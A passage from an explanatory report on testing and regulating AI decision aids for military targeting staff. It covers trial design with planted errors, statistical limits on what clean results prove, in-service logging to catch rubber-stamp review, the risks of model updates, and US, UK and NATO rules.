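Testers can check visibility largely by computer. Ten independent on-off changes give 1,024 possible displays, and software can inspect them all for each test situation. Checking the changes one at a time would miss faults that appear only when changes are combined. For example, one change might move warnings to a side panel and another might close that panel to save space, hiding the warnings.

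An override needs to be tested while the officer is busy, because a high workload reading could cause the interface to reverse it. If the officer restores a hidden map layer and the interface hides it again 30 seconds later, the override hasn't worked.

Tests of an interface's stated uncertainty need to measure more than calibration. Suppose two systems each label 80 percent of vehicles correctly. System A gives every label a probability of 80 percent. System B gives half its labels 95 percent and the other half 65 percent, and the labels in each half are correct at those rates. Both systems are calibrated, but only B shows the officer which labels to check. B therefore gets a lower, and better, Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

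- System A: 0.80 × 0.20² + 0.20 × 0.80² = 0.16
- System B, 95 percent labels: 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.05
- System B, 65 percent labels: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² ≈ 0.23
- System B overall: about 0.14

Testers can check the last property by causing faults, such as unplugging the eye tracker or cutting the network. The worst faults are silent ones, such as a heart sensor that fails but keeps sending its last reading, because the software may then treat the officer as calm for the rest of the watch. The interface should announce the fault and return to a layout the officer has practised with. It should also release held messages in order of urgency, because 40 messages arriving at once could cause the overload the interface was meant to prevent.

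### Designing the trial

Automated checks can't show whether people make better decisions with the interface. That requires a trial with real command staffs in their usual roles, because a staff catches some errors when one member questions another. The trial should last a full watch, since a ten-minute session can't show the effects of boredom or fatigue. It should include radio calls, visitors and a shift handover, at a tempo taken from the records of large exercises.

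As in training, testers need to plant realistic errors in the recommendations, but rarely enough that the staff don't start to expect them. The staff should know that the system can be wrong, as they would on duty, but not when it will be. Testers should also plant wrong adaptations. For example, they could make the interface treat a calm officer as overloaded just before an important message arrives, to see whether anyone notices that it has held the message back.

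A comparison with no aid at all can only show that some part of the software helps. Four groups would show which part.

| Group | What its result shows when compared with the group above |
| --- | --- |
| Usual tools, no aid | |
| Good fixed display | Whether better design helps |
| Same display, with changes at times copied from another team | Whether the changes help when they are badly timed |
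| Same display, with changes triggered by the team's own state | Whether the timing helps |

Each team should use only one version, so that practice with one doesn't affect the results for another, as it may have in the Texas A&M cue experiment. This requires more people. Testers should group teams by experience, then randomly assign the teams within each group to versions.

Decision quality should be the main score. Before the trial, experienced officers can agree on which decisions the available evidence would support at each point. Assessors who don't know which display a team used can then compare the team's decisions with that list. They should judge each decision by what the team could have known when making it, since a careless decision can turn out well by luck. Speed should matter only for meeting deadlines, so a decision made too late to use counts as a failure, but one made 20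 seconds early earns no extra credit.

The main score should also exclude users' ratings of how much they like the interface, because these can miss a real improvement, as they did with the Dutch naval crews. Testers who question staff about their awareness, as Vogl and colleagues did with pilots, should ask about the battle, not about what the automation has been doing.

The testers should also publish their main measure and pass mark before they start. Otherwise they could collect 20 measures and report only the few that improved.

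### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the staff reject all 60 planted errors. The true rate of acceptance could still be well above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out only the rates that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate still possible is then:

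(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 60 trials, it gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 60, or 5 percent, so an officer might still accept one in 20 wrong recommendations. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 300 trials in which the staff accept no errors. If they accept one of the 60 errors, the limit rises from 5 percent to about 8 percent.

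Sixty trials are rarely independent, because a careful officer tends to be careful every time. If each person faces m planted errors, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (always the same). The table assumes that ρ is 0.3 and that nobody accepts an error.

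| Officers | Planted errors for each | Effective trials | Acceptance rate could still be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| 12 | 5 | 27 | 10% |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 17% |

Testers can't estimate ρ from a trial in which no officer accepted an error, because everyone's results are identical. They have to estimate it from earlier exercises in which some officers accepted errors. When a staff reviews recommendations together, the whole team counts as one person in this calculation.

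Comparing two displays takes even more data. Suppose officers accept 20 percent of planted errors with a fixed display and 10 percent with an adaptive one. A trial would need about 200 independent planted errors in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If each officer sees five errors and ρ is 0.3, each group needs 440 errors and 88 officers. Few armed forces would release that many staff officers for a software test. A trial of realistic size can expose a bad interface, but it probably can't show which of two good ones is better, so much of the evidence has to come from actual use.

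### What to record in service

Once staff are using the interface on duty, it should keep a record of each decision:

- the recommendation, its stated confidence and the software version
- the evidence on the screen, and which items the officer opened
- any adaptation in force, what triggered it and when it ended
- the time the officer spent, and how many other recommendations were waiting
- any override, whether of the recommendation or of an adaptation, and the reason for it

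The record has to preserve the screen as it appeared at the time, because someone may correct the database afterwards. With that record, investigators of a strike like the one at Minab could check what the officers saw.

Units also need to learn later whether the recommendations were right, at least for a random sample of them. They can then tell from the records whether review is becoming a formality. The figures below are invented.

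| Measure | First month | Sixth month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical time on an easy case | 60 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Typical time on a hard case | 150 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Reviews in which the officer opened the image | 80% | 25% |
| Recommendations accepted | 91% | 98% |
| Recommendations that were right | 90% | 90% |

Faster review could simply mean that officers have become more skilled. But skilled people still slow down for hard cases, and these officers no longer do. The last two rows are worse. In the sixth month, officers accepted 98 of every 100 recommendations, but only 90 were right, so at least eight of the ten wrong ones got through. In the first month, the same calculation guarantees only one. In general, the smallest possible share of wrong recommendations accepted is:

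(acceptance rate − accuracy) ÷ (1 − accuracy)

The true share can be much higher because officers also reject some correct recommendations. A unit can still calculate this minimum every week without planting any errors.

Other warning signs include approvals in rapid bursts, the same reason pasted into every override, and one officer making nearly all the rejections. A drop in overrides of the interface's own changes is harder to interpret, because the changes may have improved or the officers may have given up on overriding them.

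Officers who know that software is timing them may leave each recommendation open for a minute without reading it. A test of whether they catch planted errors is harder to cheat on, but it should be run only in exercises, because an error that everyone missed in a live queue could lead to a real strike.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes writing after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and having independent boards investigate every AI-related failure. The boards should also examine errors that staff caught in time.

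### Why an update reopens the question

Officers calibrate their trust to a particular version of the software. Suppose engineers run 1,000 past cases through an old model and its replacement.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 94 percent, but the new model fails in 30 cases that the old one got right. If most of the 30 involve bridges, officers who learned over months that bridge labels were reliable will check them least. They will also waste time checking some of the 70 cases the new model has fixed. The unit should see lists of the new failures and the fixed cases before the update goes live.

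Sixty clean trials with the old model are weak evidence about the new one. The new model's errors may be more plausible, and a more fluent explanation may make them easier to accept. An update to the confidence display, the map layers or the workload thresholds can also invalidate other test results, such as those for predictability or visibility.

For every update, engineers should replay past cases and recheck all the possible displays, which they can do within hours. An update that introduces a new model or a new way of presenting recommendations also needs a full trial, in which real staff use the interface with planted errors. Calibration can also fail without any change to the software, for example when the enemy uses a new decoy or the unit moves from desert to forest.

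Software that learns from its user is also harder to test. The Dutch naval trigger learned each officer's average reply time, so its behaviour could change gradually without an update. Designers could freeze the learned values during a watch and limit how much they change between watches, so the interface stays within the range testers examined.

### What military rules require

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface should, for instance, show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

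The directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, but the boundary is unclear for targeting aids. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapon systems includes those that cue possible targets to an operator or rank selected targets. A recommendation screen built into an air-defence battery therefore falls under the directive, but a separate planning system that feeds many weapons, as Maven does, may not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain itself, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the directive.

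The directive sets no numerical standard for an interface. It makes a senior official oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set, and it allows unintended attacks at any "acceptable" rate. Its requirements for updates are stronger. After the first operational tests, the military must test further changes to make sure critical safety features still work, and watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing.

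These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

The memorandum covers AI throughout national security, so it applies to decision aids. It requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and it orders officials to propose standard testing methods within 120 days. Suppliers must not be able to alter an AI system materially without the government's knowledge and approval, which would protect officers from unannounced model changes. But the memorandum also requires rapid adoption of the most advanced models from several suppliers, so officers would have to recalibrate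 their trust more often and testers would have less time between versions.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes more detailed rules in a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require human supervision, ways for operators to intervene, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check the systems, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The rules would not be binding until the bill became law.

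MIL-STD-1472 is broader and covers human engineering in all kinds of military systems and equipment. A catalogue lists the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020), revision H, as the current version. The general requirements in the Department of Defense's *MIL STD- Human Engineering* forbid designs that demand more of operators than they are capable of, but set no numerical limit on workload. The standard does give numbers for simpler matters. For example, the previous revision, the Department of Defense's *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012), requires a computer to show that it is working if it will take more than 1.0 second to respond.

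An interface built from components that comply with MIL-STD-1472 may still not comply itself. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) describes an audit of ready-made screen components for space software against revision H of the standard. Whoever built the finished application was still responsible for many of the items that did not apply to the components.

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2024, applies to AI across defence, including decision aids. It requires teams to manage an AI system's risks throughout its life and to address how people understand and control it. NATO's principles of responsible use, which allies adopted in 2021, also cover AI generally. They call for AI that is lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable and governable, and for steps to reduce bias. Governability includes suitable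 interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch a system off.

| Rule | Does it cover decision aids? | Does it set a number for trustworthiness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Only as part of a weapon system | No |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | No |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Yes | No, although it has numbers for details such as response time |
| JSP 936 | Yes | No general pass mark |
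| NATO's principles | Yes | No |

A supplier could therefore satisfy these rules without showing how often officers accept the software's mistakes. Buyers can require this information in the contract, and the 2012 revision of MIL-STD-1472 already calls for the government to tailor the standard to each contract. For example, a contract could require evidence that officers accept fewer than 5 percent of planted errors, specify how many independent trials must support that claim, and require a new test whenever the model changes.
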